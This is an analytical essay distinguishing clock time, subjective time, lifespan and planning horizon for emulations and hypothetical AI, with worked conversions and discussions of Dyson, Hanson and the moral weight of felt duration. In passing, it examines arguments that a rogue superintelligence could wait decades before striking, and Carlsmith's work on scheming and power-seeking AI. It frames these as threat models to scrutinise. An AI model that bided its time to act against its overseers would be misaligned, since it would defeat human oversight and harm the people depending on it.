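# Clock time, subjective time and planning horizon in arguments about long-lived minds

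## Three quantities: how fast, how long and how far ahead

An artificial mind could differ from a human one in how fast it thinks, how long it lasts and how far ahead it plans. Philosophers, economists and computer scientists have written about all three differences, mostly in discussing two hypothetical kinds of mind. One is an AI system far more capable than people. The other is an *emulation*, a computer model of a particular human brain that thinks as that person would and that its owner can run at different speeds. Arguments about such minds often confuse the three differences. A typical argument is that such a mind can wait for centuries because it thinks a million times faster than we do and never dies.

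That sentence claims that the mind is fast, that it will last, and that gains centuries away affect its choices now. The long view doesn't follow from the speed and the long life, though the word "so" implies that it does. "Can wait" may mean only that the mind will still exist in three hundred years, which a long enough life does secure. It may also mean that the mind will pass up a smaller gain today for a larger one then, which depends on what it wants. Speed, if it affects waiting at all, could just as easily make the mind less willing to wait, because at a million times human speed a century holds a hundred million years' worth of thinking. Yampolskiy, in *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking*, reasons in much this way from an AI that may be immortal and experience time differently, though he also gives it long-term goals, and his conclusion depends mostly on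 those goals.

### Definitions and the basic conversion

*Clock time*, written t, is time measured by an ordinary clock outside the mind. Older texts also call it physical, objective, wall-clock or sidereal time. *Subjective time* is the amount of thinking a mind does, expressed as the time a human would need to do it. Whether the mind also feels it as duration is a separate question, which Mogensen's *Welfare and felt duration* discusses in connection with pain. The *speed ratio*, s, is subjective time per unit of clock time. A human has s = 1, a mind that thinks a thousand times faster has s = 1,000, and a paused mind has s = 0.

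When s is constant, the conversion is a multiplication:

subjective time = s × t

When s changes, subjective time is found by multiplying s by the length of each stretch of clock time and adding the results (or, if s varies smoothly, by integrating s over t). For example, a hypothetical mind runs at s = 1,000 for one clock day, its operators pause it for seven days, and it then runs at s = 10 for thirty. In those thirty-eight clock days it goes through 1,000 + 0 + 300 = 1,300 subjective days, a little over three and a half years. Its average speed ratio is about 34, although it never ran at that speed.

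The idea predates most of the AI writing that relies on it. In *Time without end*, the physicist Freeman Dyson (1979) asked how life might continue in a universe that keeps cooling, and supposed that a creature adapted to the cold would live at a rate proportional to its temperature. He defined subjective time as the integral of temperature over clock time, scaled so that a creature at 300 kelvin, roughly our own temperature, has about one moment of consciousness per second. In the notation used here, s is the temperature in kelvin divided by 300. A creature at 3 kelvin therefore has s = 0.01 and takes a century of clock time to live one subjective year.

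Two conversions come up often. At s = 1,000, one clock day is 1,000 subjective days, or about 2.7 years. At s = 1,000,000, one clock week is seven million subjective days, or about 19,200 years. Published figures are less exact. The economist Robin Hanson describes a society of emulations in *The Age of Em* (2016), and *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, a Reason article about his predictions, gives the subjective time per day at s = 1,000 as "more than three subjective years". Sam Harris, in a TED talk transcribed by Digitalcast, rounds the week at s = 1,000,000 up to 20,000 years. Neither error does any harm in its context. But it is easy to divide by s instead of multiplying, and at s = 1,000 that mistake makes the answer wrong by a factor of a million.

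*Lifespan* is how long a mind persists. *Planning horizon* is how far ahead outcomes still affect a mind's choices, measured in clock time unless a writer says otherwise. This horizon is seldom sharp, since for most minds later outcomes count for less. *AIXIjs* (2017), which presents a demonstration program for reinforcement learning (training agents by reward), deals with this by setting the horizon at the distance that includes all but a small chosen fraction of the available reward.

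*Planning depth*, which is easily confused with planning horizon, is how many steps ahead a mind can work out the consequences of its actions. *Monte Carlo Planning method estimates planning horizons during interactive social exchange* (2015) uses "planning horizon" in this sense. Its model players, an investor and a trustee in a game of limited length, plan zero, two or seven steps ahead. They give full weight to any payoff within that range, however late it comes. Planning depth limits only how far ahead a mind can calculate, so a mind may care a great deal about the next century without being able to work out how its actions will affect that century.

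*Task horizon* is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, describes the horizon at a 50% success rate as the amount of serial human labour a system can replace, and warns against reading it as the time a system can work on its own. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. Task horizon therefore doesn't measure how fast a system works, how long it stays in service or how far ahead it plans. A model with a two-hour task horizon might finish a two-hour task in twenty minutes, stay in service for a year and give no weight to anything that happens after the task ends.

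### Each one without the other two

Suppose that a firm starts an emulation at s = 1,000 to check one contract, deletes it after ten clock minutes, and has somehow made it care only about checking the contract well. The emulation lives for ten minutes of clock time and almost a week of subjective time, and its planning horizon ends with the contract. Its short life resembles those in *The Age of Em*, where most emulations are temporary copies that end after a short task. Its narrow goal is an extra assumption, because Hanson's emulations are copies of people and would presumably keep a person's concern for what comes afterwards. Still, running fast does not rule out such a goal.

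A very slow mind, with s = 0.001, could control a reservoir's sluice gates for 500 clock years, kept running by generations of engineers. It would open the gates when the water was high and shut them when it was low, without considering the reservoir's future state. It would have lasted longer than any of the engineers lived, but would have done only half a year's thinking and have almost no planning horizon.

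The remaining case needs no technology. A woman of seventy plants an oak forest for people not yet born. She thinks at human speed and may have fifteen years left. She decides where to put each sapling by considering what the place will look like in 150 years, a horizon ten times as long as the life she may have left.

In each case one quantity is high while the other two are low, so a high value of one doesn't guarantee a high value of another. They may still go together in practice. Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), thinks it plausible that there will be demand for agents with long-term objectives. A customer who wants such an agent to run a factory will probably also want it to last. In that example, a long planning horizon and a long life go together because the customer wants both, so an argument that relies on this link needs evidence about what customers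 want.

Reinforcement-learning theory has long treated how long an agent runs and how far ahead it looks as separate quantities, mainly for bookkeeping. *AIXIjs* has one variable for the agent's current age and another for its look-ahead. Hutter's *General Discounting versus Average Reward* first adds up reward over the agent's whole lifespan, then considers a moving horizon, in which the agent looks the same number of cycles ahead at every age. An agent with a moving horizon of ten cycles could run for ever without looking any further ahead. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) allows for an agent that does not care what happens after a certain time step, but that condition does not require the agent to stop running then.

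In practice, a designer also can't set the horizon equal to the lifespan. Hutter points out in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* that the lifespan is usually unknown in advance, because how long people are willing to run an agent depends on how good its outputs turn out to be. The designer therefore needs another rule, and Hutter considers keeping the horizon fixed, letting it grow as the agent ages, and making it infinite.

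The rule an agent uses to weight later rewards affects what it does. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a toy problem in which an agent can take a reward of 10 at once or follow a branch with rewards of 0, 50 and then −50. An agent that gives later rewards hardly any weight takes the 10, and one that gives them moderate weight goes for the 50. An agent that weights them almost fully also takes the 10, because the later loss nearly cancels the 50. An observer who sees an agent take the 10 therefore can't tell whether it is very short-sighted or very far-sighted. The agent's speed and lifespan don't affect the result.

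### What "a thousand-year mind" can mean

Both lifespan and planning horizon can be measured in clock time or subjective time, so a number of years is ambiguous unless the unit is stated. Bostrom and Yudkowsky, in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2014), raise the problem with the example of an emulation sentenced to four years in prison for a crime. At a speedup of s = 1,000, four clock years are 4,000 subjective years, while four subjective years last about a day and a half of clock time. They lean towards subjective time where the length of an experience matters morally, but they offer this as a principle to consider and do not argue for it.

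Careful writers also omit which clock they mean. In an interview with MIT IDE, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's initiative on the digital economy, Hanson says that emulations typically run at 1,000 times human speed and that most are copies lasting "only a few hours", but not whether those hours are clock time or subjective time. Three clock hours at that speed would be 125 subjective days, enough for a substantial project. Three subjective hours would take about eleven seconds of clock time. In the next sentence he does specify, giving longer-lived emulations a useful career of perhaps "a subjective century", which is about five weeks of clock time.

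The table lists five things a writer might mean by "a thousand-year mind". It uses an invented speed ratio of 1,000 throughout.

| Reading | In clock time | In subjective time | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock lifespan of 1,000 years | 1,000 years | 1,000,000 years | How far ahead the mind looks |
| Subjective lifespan of 1,000 years | 1 year | 1,000 years | How far ahead the mind looks |
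| Clock planning horizon of 1,000 years | 1,000 years | 1,000,000 years | How long the mind lasts |
| Subjective planning horizon of 1,000 years | 1 year | 1,000 years | How long the mind lasts |
| 1,000 years of thinking in every clock year | 1 year | 1,000 years | How long the mind lasts and how far ahead it looks |

A slow mind experiences less time than passes on the clock. Grace (2015), in *Time flies when robots rule the earth*, reports Hanson's middle estimate for the slowest emulations worth running as about one ten-billionth of human speed, with a range of eight orders of magnitude around it. At the middle figure, a clock lifespan of a thousand years allows about three seconds of thinking, and Grace comments that "Immortality looks a lot like dying".

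The planning horizon is also hard to specify because a mind may make its choices according to its own way of keeping time. Carlsmith, in *Scheming AIs* (2023), separates "model time" from "calendar time" and says he is unsure how models will think about time at different stages of their training. In his earlier report he also notes that an AI could stop and start its internal clock, so a limit in the AI's own time might not hold it to any particular date. Reinforcement learning adds a third unit, the step, which may last a millisecond in one system and a day in another. These are good reasons to give horizons in clock time by default, since we also use it to measure how long forests take to grow and when contracts fall due.

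### Why human experience hides the difference

People have rarely needed to distinguish these quantities because, as Bostrom and Yudkowsky observe, subjective time does not vary significantly among biological humans. We misjudge how long we have been waiting, and a stimulant may make an hour seem longer, but on their account these are errors of perception, and the brain probably still computes at much the same speed. Since s stays near 1, a calendar year is also roughly a year of thinking, and people can use the word "year" for both.

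Human lifespans and human plans are also of similar length. A mortgage, a career and raising a child each take up a good part of an adult life and seldom run far past the end of it. Someone with fifty years ahead usually has more reason to save than someone with five, so among people a long life expectancy is fair evidence of a long planning horizon. The woman with her oaks is an exception, and we tend to admire her as one. For our own species, we can therefore use how long someone will live to estimate roughly how much thinking they will do and how far ahead they will plan. Both estimates could be wrong for an artificial mind.

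Four kinds of claim about long-lived minds depend on using the right quantity. The first is that such minds will be patient, with a lifespan or a speed given as the reason. The second is that humans can, or cannot, bargain with them. A week's pause between offers might give one party 19,200 years of thinking and the other a week. The third is that overseers will, or will not, have time to act. This depends on the clock time between the first sign of trouble they could detect and the point after which nobody can undo the harm, and on how much thinking the AI can do in that time. The fourth is that the values of a long-lived mind will drift, or stay fixed, over a thousand years. People who make this claim often don't specify whether they mean years of clock time or years as the mind experiences them.

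## Speed of thought and what subjective time means

The speed ratio s compares amounts of thinking, so any figure for it depends on what counts as thinking. Writers on fast minds use "subjective time" for at least four things: the number of processing steps a machine runs, the useful thinking it gets done, how long the time feels, and how much the mind has lived through and remembers. These usually change together in people, but in machines one can change without the others, as happens in some unusual moments of human life.

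### Steps, thoughts, feelings and memories

Imagine two computers checking the same contract. One runs twice as many steps per second as the other, but its program needs twice as many steps to reach each conclusion. Both computers therefore reach every conclusion at the same moment. They have the same speed ratio, because s measures the thinking that gets done, not the number of steps. Similarly, if two language models write at the same rate, but one writes 10,000 words of working before each 100-word answer and the other writes only the answer, the first takes about a hundred times as long to answer. The extra words count as thinking if they improve the answer, but they may be padding, and we can't tell which from the writing speed alone.

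Quick reactions are also poor evidence of a lot of thought. Mogensen reports that an assassin fly needs only 6 to 9 milliseconds to process an image and prepare an action, while human photoreceptors take 30 to 60 milliseconds just to begin signalling the brain. The fly is much faster than we are at catching prey, but this doesn't imply that it thinks more in a day.

How long an experience feels can differ from how long it seems afterwards. Lee (2013), in *Subjective Duration*, mentions anaesthetics that reportedly stop patients from remembering pain without preventing it. He also discusses an experiment by Stetson and colleagues, who had people fall from a platform while watching a display that alternated slightly too fast for them to make out. Falling did not help them make it out, but they judged afterwards that their own fall had lasted much longer than someone else's. Emulations could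 separate work from memory more thoroughly. An operator could run one for a subjective week, keep the report it wrote, and then restore the copy saved at the start of the week, which would remember none of the work.

### How fast could a machine think?

Yudkowsky (2008) gives the best-known large figure in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, using the example of a mind that runs a million times faster than a human one. Such a mind would get through a subjective year in about 31 seconds of clock time. Others put the ratio at ten million, because a transistor can switch a billion times a second while a neuron fires perhaps a hundred times. According to Mogensen, Hanson puts the ratio in the millions for signal speed and in the billions for how fast a circuit can change its state. The estimates differ so widely mainly because they compare different components.

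These ratios all compare the speeds of components, not the speed of thought. A neuron combines signals from many other neurons before it fires, whereas a transistor only switches on or off. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013) describes a rule from neuroscience that since neurons fire about a hundred times a second, a mental act that takes one second can contain at most about a hundred sequential steps. The brain makes up for this by doing billions of things at once. To copy the brain at ten million times its natural speed, a machine would have to complete a billion of these steps every second. At a clock rate of a billion ticks per second, it would have one tick for each step, in which it would have to update every neuron. At a million times natural speed, it would have ten ticks. Hardware with a separate circuit for each neuron might manage that, but a processor that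 updated the neurons one at a time would be far too slow.

Heat is another constraint. A human brain uses about 20 watts. If a machine used as much energy per operation as the brain does, running ten million times faster would take 200 megawatts, all of which would become heat. Engineers may find operations that use much less energy, so this doesn't rule out such speeds, but it does mean that nobody can work out a future mind's speed from the clock rate of its chips. A hundredfold speedup would avoid most of these objections and still give a mind more than three months of thinking in every clock day.

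A machine also needn't do all its thinking at one speed. It might learn a skill slowly and then put it into a small program that runs very fast. Yudkowsky considers an AI that already uses much of the world's computing power and is hard to speed up. He says its thinking as a whole might be slower than ours, but it should still beat us at arithmetic. A single speed ratio suits an emulation, which thinks as a person does. An AI of another design may have one ratio for arithmetic and a very different one for guessing what a stranger wants. A single value of s for such an AI is an average over some mix of tasks, and anyone who gives one should state the mix.

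### The doubling argument

A fast mind might use its speed to design faster computers, and so become even faster. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, calls this a speed explosion. He distinguishes it from an intelligence explosion, in which each machine designs a more intelligent one, and points out that either could happen without the other. He traces the argument to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff in 1985 and quotes a short version from Yudkowsky's 1996 essay "Staring into the Singularity".

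The argument assumes that computing speed doubles with every two subjective years of research and that AI researchers think as fast as their computers allow. The scenario starts when the AI researchers match human ones.

| Doubling | Speed ratio during the work | Subjective time needed | Clock time needed | Total clock time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 2 years | 2 years | 2 years |
| 2nd | 2 | 2 years | 1 year | 3 years |
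| 3rd | 4 | 2 years | 6 months | 3.5 years |
| 4th | 8 | 2 years | 3 months | 3.75 years |
| 10th | 512 | 2 years | about 1.4 days | just under 4 years |

The clock intervals form a series with a finite sum:

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4

After n doublings the researchers have worked for 2n subjective years, and the clock has advanced by 4(1 − 1/2ⁿ) years. The number of doublings has no limit, so speed passes every finite value within four clock years. If the researchers benefit from each small improvement at once, instead of waiting for a full doubling, the end comes sooner. Writing u for the subjective years worked so far, the speed ratio is 2^(u/2), and u grows at that rate:

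du/dt = 2^(u/2)

Solving this gives s = 1/(1 − t × ln 2 / 2), which becomes infinite at t = 2/ln 2, or about 2.9 years.

The mathematics is sound, but the premise that computing speed doubles every two subjective years needs a defence. People had observed it doubling every two clock years while human beings did the research. Papworth (2005), in the blog post *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*, quotes the opening of the 1996 essay, in which the doubling comes first every two years, then every two years of work, and then every two subjective years. For human researchers, who have s = 1, the three versions amount to much the same thing. If the researchers have s = 2, the next doubling takes two clock years under a law about clock time, but only one under a law about subjective time. We can't determine which law is right by observing human engineers, and the whole conclusion depends on the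 answer.

Hanson (1996) objected to this step the same year. In a mailing list message, *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110*, he told Yudkowsky that it would take a more detailed argument to show that computer power doubles every two subjective years.

Assuming that Moore's law, the regular doubling in computing power, concerns clock time would be just as careless. Yudkowsky recalls asking the inventor Ray Kurzweil why his chart of the law continued at the same pace after computers had become a billion times as powerful as a human brain. In an off-the-cuff reply, Kurzweil seemed to suggest that the work might get harder at the same rate as the researchers got better at it. Yudkowsky saw no reason why the rates should match.

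Some of the work probably speeds up with the researchers, while some, such as building a factory, does not. If, to use invented figures, each doubling of speed took 1.5 subjective years of thinking and half a clock year of manufacturing, successive doublings would take 2 years, 1.25 years, 0.875 years and so on, shrinking towards half a year. The sum of these intervals grows without limit, so speed never becomes infinite, although it ends up doubling nearly twice a year. Even a fixed delay of one day per doubling would keep speed finite.

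Faster tools alone may not speed up researchers' work much. The essay *Sustained Strong Recursion* imagines giving engineers at the chip maker Intel computers from 1998, or sealed ones from 2018. Its rough estimate is that little would change in either case, with a doubling taking seventeen or nineteen months instead of eighteen. If that is right, tools were not the main limit on the engineers' pace. The main limit may have been their own thinking, which would support the subjective-time law, or it may have been the factories.

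Yudkowsky did not defend the argument as a forecast for long. In *Re: Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument* (1998), he described it as an illustration of positive feedback and said that nothing justified assuming that AIs would have the same doubling time as people. By 2013 he claimed only that research ought to go substantially faster if the researchers ran on computers. He no longer expected Moore's law to matter much, because an AI could improve its algorithms or spread to more of the existing hardware without waiting for new chips. He also noted that the doubling of serial speed, the rate at which a processor does one thing after another, had broken down in 2004, while the number of transistors on a chip kept rising. More transistors let a computer do more things at once, which is different from doing each thing sooner.

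### Why many copies are not one faster mind

A thousand copies of an emulation running at human speed do a thousand subjective days of thinking per clock day, and so does one emulation at s = 1,000. In that clock day, the fast emulation can follow one line of thought for almost three subjective years, but no line of thought among the copies can run for more than one day. The fast emulation could also do the copies' jobs one after another, if its memory was good enough. The copies can replace the fast emulation only when the work divides into parts that can be done at the same time. This is true of searching an archive, but not of a proof in which each result is needed to find the next.

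Yudkowsky treats time as an economic resource, which he defines as the ability of events to happen one after another. People could not have invented the jet plane at the same time as the internal combustion engine, however many inventors they had. He infers from Intel's decision not to hire twice as many researchers that the company expects its most valuable discoveries to depend on ones it hasn't made yet. Computers are very good at long sequences of events. He estimates that a 2013 processor could run about 10¹⁴ events in a row in one day, while a conversation with a remark every five seconds would contain about 10¹² remarks after 150,000 years without a break.

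*How Long Before Superintelligence?* argues that a company or the scientific community can do things no individual can, but is not an intellect, and nobody can have a real-time conversation with it. Subjective years added up across many copies therefore measure labour, like the person-years in a building contract, rather than the age or experience of a single mind.

### Language models and elapsed time

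METR found that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. This suggests a speed ratio below ten on those tasks, far less than a million. The ratio covers the whole job, so a model's output in words per second is a poor substitute for it.

A language model can only guess how much time has passed from what it has read and written, unless someone puts the time into the text or gives the model a clock to consult. It produces text in small units called tokens and computes each one from the text so far, in the same way whether the previous token came a millisecond ago or a month ago. It could estimate the time by counting its own tokens, but the estimate would be wrong once its operators paused it or moved it to faster hardware.

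Lee makes a similar point about experience. He argues that a lot of information might flow through a creature's mind without giving it any sense of duration if it had no mechanism that used the flow to keep time, so a fast mind may not notice that it is fast.

### Does a fast mind's pain last longer?

The feeling of time has mattered most in ethics. In their prison example, Bostrom and Yudkowsky lean towards the view that subjective length is what counts morally, which they call the principle of subjective rate of time. Mogensen says that Shulman and Bostrom (2021) rely on the same intuition when they argue that digital minds could account for most of the well-being that will ever exist. On this view, we measure the length of a pain by multiplying clock time by the speed of the computing, so an hour of pain at s = 1,000 would count as almost six weeks.

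Lee gives an example that makes this view attractive. In it, you must spend an hour in pain, either at normal speed or with all the processing in your brain running twice as fast. The pain is equally intense either way. Most people would presumably choose normal speed, because the sped-up hour would be just like two ordinary hours of pain.

Mogensen rejects the principle. His argument has five premises:

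1. If subjective duration makes a pain worse, it must be because of how long the pain feels. Someone who has six minutes of pain and believes it was five is no better off for believing it.
2. We understand the feeling of duration too poorly to judge its importance without a theory of what it consists in.
3. If it consists in the speed of our thoughts compared with outside events, it does not make a pain worse in itself.
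4. If it consists in the number of separate frames that make up an experience, it does not make a pain worse in itself either.
5. No other theory that he knows of does better.

He concludes that felt duration, as distinct from clock duration, probably does not matter in itself, though he presents this as a challenge to defenders of the principle, not a proof.

The theory about the speed of thought comes from Arstila and Phillips, who use it to explain why time seems to slow down in accidents. A student whose steering failed at 60 miles an hour said the car seemed to take five minutes to stop, though it took a few seconds. According to the theory, the student's thoughts had sped up, so outside events seemed slow. Mogensen sees no reason why faster thoughts during a pain should make it worse. They could do so indirectly, for example by making someone dread what comes next, but he thinks they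 would then probably make the pain more intense, whereas the question was about its length.

Merino-Rajme defends the frame theory, which holds that experience comes in short units and that an event feels longer the more of them it fills. If so, twice as many units of pain might seem to be twice as much pain. Mogensen replies that a mind with continuous experience seems possible. If we counted each unbroken stretch of its consciousness as one unit, eight hours of pain would be no worse for it than one second, which is absurd.

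He then looks for other reasons the number of frames might matter. Shorter frames could reveal peaks of pain that longer ones average out, but a steady pain has no peaks. Or each frame might be a brief flash of experience followed by an unconscious gap, so that a faster rate would fill more of the hour with pain. If a flash lasts x milliseconds and a gap lasts y, the pain can become at most 1 + y/x times as bad. With invented values of 10 and 30 milliseconds, it would be less than four times as bad even in a mind running a million times faster. Besides, the pain would then be worse because it took up more clock time.

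Many people still believe in the principle because of a thought experiment described by Mogensen. Probes record everything that happens in Simone's nervous system throughout her life. After her death, people use the recording to simulate her life several times, once in under an hour and once over decades. If a simulation can be conscious at all, each run has the same experiences in the same order and feels the same from the inside. It is natural to conclude that her pains are equally bad in every run, however long the run takes.

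Mogensen objects that we can't call two runs the same from the inside until we have decided which moments to compare. If we go by the clock, ten minutes after the start one Simone may be a schoolgirl and another a newborn. If we go by subjective time, we assume what we wanted to prove. Nor can we accept just any pairing in which the matched moments feel the same. We could pair each moment t of a steady one-second pain with the moment 2t of a steady two-second pain, and each pair would feel the same, yet the longer pain is surely worse. He also considers the argument that every run carries out the same computation. But the standard theory of computation leaves out how long each step takes, which he thinks is a known weakness in it as an account of the mind.

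The best reply is probably to pair the moments by the steps of the computation. This pairing doesn't depend on how long anything feels, so it doesn't assume the conclusion. It also deals with the steady pains. If the mind runs at the same speed in both cases, the two-second pain has twice as many steps and is worse. If the two-second pain is the one-second pain run at half speed, it is much less obviously worse. But if the number of steps matters, an inefficient program that takes twice as many steps to produce the same experience would suffer twice as much, which is surely wrong. Defenders of the principle would have to say which steps count, which requires the kind of theory that Mogensen says is missing.

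Measuring pain by clock time also has a problem. If someone ran Simone's worst minute so slowly that it took a century, it would count as about fifty million times worse, even though she would have the same thoughts and sensations.

Lee has doubts about both measures. He thinks experience is a series of short episodes, each with its own sense of before and after, and that a longer stretch has no felt length except how long it seems when we look back. It follows that a fast mind and a slow one with the same steady pain for five clock minutes may not differ in how the pain itself feels. It also follows that, for an ordinary person, fifteen minutes of steady pain feels no different from five, which is harder to believe. Lee accepts that his view conflicts with some common beliefs. We don't think, for instance, that making someone remember a pain as short would make the pain any less bad. If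 he is right, we may have less reason for our preferences about amounts of pain than we suppose.

Nobody has yet shown that multiplying clock time by speed gives the right measure of suffering. It can still be the right measure of thinking done, which is what matters for strategy. A mind that does a thousand days of analysis in a clock day has the results whether the day felt long, short or like nothing. The feeling matters to strategy only if it changes what the mind does. An emulation of an impatient person, waiting one clock day at s = 1,000 for a reply to an offer, would wait nearly three subjective years and might well break off the talks. Another kind of AI might log the same delay and carry on.

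## Persistence: how long a mind lasts and by which clock

Suppose a firm makes an emulation, stores it on a disk for a century without running it, and then runs it for one hour at s = 1,000. The emulation is a hundred years old by the clock, has run for an hour, and has done about six weeks of thinking. The century matters if disks decay, the hour matters if processors wear out with use, and the six weeks matter if we want to know how much its opinions could have changed.

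*Clock lifespan* is the clock time from a mind's start to its end, including pauses. *Subjective lifespan* is how much thinking the mind does in that time, and *running time* is how much of that time it is switched on. For a human, the three are about the same, apart from questions about how to count sleep.

### Hazard by the clock and hazard by use

Fire, war, bankruptcy and careless administrators can all end an artificial mind, however fast or slowly it thinks. Let λ be their combined *hazard rate*, the chance per clock year that the mind ends. If λ stays constant, the chance of surviving t clock years is e^(−λt) and the expected life is 1/λ clock years. If the mind does s years of thinking per clock year, its expected subjective life is s/λ years.

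If every mind faced a hazard of 1% per clock year, a figure invented for illustration, each would last 100 clock years on average. That is 100 subjective years for a mind at human speed, 100,000 for one at s = 1,000, and about 37 subjective days for one at s = 0.001. Half the minds would be gone after 69 clock years, and about one in seven would still exist after 200.

Other risks grow with use. A mind might corrupt its own memory slightly as it thinks, or become set in its ways until its owner replaces it. Let μ be the hazard from such wear per subjective year. A clock year of running then carries a hazard of λ + μs, which gives:

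expected clock life = 1/(λ + μs)

expected subjective life = s/(λ + μs)

The table keeps λ at 1% a year and sets μ at an invented 0.1% per subjective year.

| Speed ratio | Clock life without wear | Subjective life without wear | Clock life with wear | Subjective life with wear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 100 years | 37 days | 100 years | 37 days |
| 1 | 100 years | 100 years | 91 years | 91 years |
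| 10 | 100 years | 1,000 years | 50 years | 500 years |
| 1,000 | 100 years | 100,000 years | 1 year | 990 years |
| 1,000,000 | 100 years | 100 million years | 9 hours | 1,000 years |

Without wear, running faster lengthens a mind's subjective life and leaves its clock life unchanged. With wear, average subjective life can't exceed 1/μ, here 1,000 years, and running faster shortens clock life. The two hazards are equal at speed s = λ/μ, which is 10 in this example. A mind running much slower than that gets more thinking done by speeding up, but one already running much faster gains almost no subjective life from more speed, and should slow down if it wants to survive into the next century.

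Backups can greatly reduce λ. Suppose an owner keeps three copies in different cities, each with a 1% chance of being lost in a given year, and replaces any lost copy at the end of the year. If the losses are independent, all three will be lost in the same year about once in a million years. But some disasters, such as a war or the owner's bankruptcy, would wipe out every copy at once. If the chance of such a disaster is only 0.1% a year, the expected clock life drops from a million years to just under a thousand, and adding a fourth copy would barely lengthen it.

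A mind with any constant hazard, however small, will almost certainly end. To have a real chance of lasting forever, its hazard must keep falling fast enough that the yearly hazards add up to a finite total. Suppose the hazard is 1% a year for the first century, half that for the second, half again for the third, and so on. The total is then 2, and the chance of never ending is e^(−2), or about 14%. Calling a mind "immortal" in the strict sense is therefore a claim about how its risks will change over an unlimited future, and the fact that software doesn't age is not nearly enough to support it.

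### Why slow retirement is cheap and risky

Hanson's emulations can choose their speed, but they have little control over λ. In *The Age of Em*, an emulation has to retire within a few subjective centuries because it can no longer compete with younger minds. At the typical s = 1,000, retirement comes within months of clock time. Hanson said on the podcast *The Jim Rutt Show* that he expects the economy these emulations work in to double in size roughly every month. A retired emulation no longer earns wages, but it can keep living cheaply by slowing down.

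An operator can double an emulation's speed by giving it twice as many processors, because its work, like a brain's, divides into many parts that a computer can do at once. Hanson thinks the cost of running an emulation stays roughly proportional to its speed from at least a million times slower than a human to at least a million times faster. Slowing from s = 1,000 to s = 0.001 should therefore cut the cost of each clock year about a millionfold. Reason describes emulations that pay such costs from their investments.

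A mind run at half speed costs half as much per clock year but needs twice as many clock years for the same amount of thought, so the total cost of that thought is unchanged. The retiree benefits from slowing down because its investments earn interest in clock time and so have longer to grow. With enough capital, it can choose a speed at which the interest covers its running costs, and never run out of money.

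Hanson says that the instability of the emulations' civilisation still limits how long a slow retiree can expect to last, as it does for human beings, who are slow by nature. He also extrapolates from past eras that the whole age of emulations might last only a year or two of clock time. If we assume, pessimistically, that retirees don't outlive the era, and so set λ at 50% a year, a retiree at s = 1 can expect two subjective years, and one at s = 0.001 can expect about eighteen hours. An emulation that kept running at s = 1,000 could expect 2,000 subjective years, if it could pay for them and wear didn't end it first. Slowing down protects the retiree's savings but gives it fewer subjective years before the next collapse.

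Slowing down also stops saving money at some point, because memory costs the same at any speed. Grace explains Hanson's reasoning with two emulations, Anna and Ben. Anna runs twice as fast as Ben and needs about twice as much computing power, but both need the same amount of memory to hold their minds. If memory costs M per clock year and computing costs c for each unit of speed, the bill is:

cost per clock year = M + cs

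When s is far above M/c, halving the speed almost halves the cost. At s = M/c it saves a quarter, and at a tenth of that speed it saves less than 5%. The slowest speed worth choosing is therefore about M/c, and Hanson uses this to reach his middle estimate of a ten-billionth of human speed. He notes in *The Ghosts Of Em* that the ratio of memory cost to computing cost has apparently changed little in four decades, which gives him some hope that it will hold. At the middle estimate, a mind that started at the Big Bang would have had a little over a year of thought. Across his full range of estimates, the figure runs from about an hour to 14,000 years. Grace gives the upper figure as a thousand years, but Hanson's fastest estimate is a millionth of human speed, and a millionth of the universe's age is nearer 14,000 years.

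Below that speed, an emulation might as well stop and become an archive copy. *The Age of Em* predicts that emulations will be able to save such copies at least every five subjective minutes, so they need lose very little in a crash. An archived mind does not wear out or experience subjective time, but λ still applies to the archive.

### Dyson's slowing mind

Dyson's 1979 paper separates clock life from subjective life more completely than any other work discussed here. Dyson wanted to know whether life could continue for ever in an expanding universe with a finite store of energy. His use of temperature to measure subjective time rests on what he calls the biological scaling hypothesis. It holds that if a creature were copied exactly, but with all its energies and the temperature of its surroundings reduced by the same factor, the copy would be alive and have the same experiences, with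 all its vital functions slower by that factor. Dyson thought the form of quantum mechanics made this plausible, but admitted that nobody could yet test it.

He gave each creature a number Q for its complexity, the information it must process in each moment of consciousness. A person giving off 200 watts at 300 kelvin, with moments lasting about a second, has a Q of about 10²³ bits. At temperature T the creature uses energy at the rate

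m = k f Q T²

where k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy, and f is 1/300 per kelvin per second. One factor of T is there because each bit costs less energy in the cold, and the other because the creature lives more slowly. Dividing this rate by fT, the number of moments per second, gives the energy cost of one moment as kQT. A moment that costs a person 200 joules at 300 kelvin would cost a suitably adapted person 2 joules at 3 kelvin.

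Slowing down as it cools isn't enough by itself to give a creature an infinite number of moments from a finite store of energy, because it also has to get rid of waste heat. Each moment uses less energy at a lower temperature, but Dyson showed that the most power a body can radiate falls as the cube of its temperature, while the heat the creature makes falls only as the square. Below about (Q/N) × 10⁻¹² kelvin, where N is the number of electrons in its radiator, the creature would make heat faster than it could radiate it. Since it can't cool below that temperature, it can't reduce its energy use below a fixed rate, and its store eventually runs out.

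Dyson's solution was hibernation. The creature is awake for only a fraction g of the time, but radiates heat all the time. If g falls in proportion to T, average heat production falls as the cube of temperature and keeps pace with the radiator. Let the temperature fall as t^(−p), where t is the age of the universe. Then:

subjective time ∝ ∫ t^(−2p) dt, which is infinite if p ≤ 1/2

energy used ∝ ∫ t^(−3p) dt, which is finite if p > 1/3

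Any p between a third and a half satisfies both conditions, and Dyson chose 3/8. On this schedule total subjective time grows without limit, as the fourth root of clock time. If life starts at 300 kelvin today, it will be at about 9.5 kelvin and awake about 3% of the time when the universe is 10,000 times its present age. Its average speed ratio, including sleep, will then be 0.001. Dyson estimated that a society as complex as the present human species could live forever on about as much energy as the Sun radiates in eight hours.

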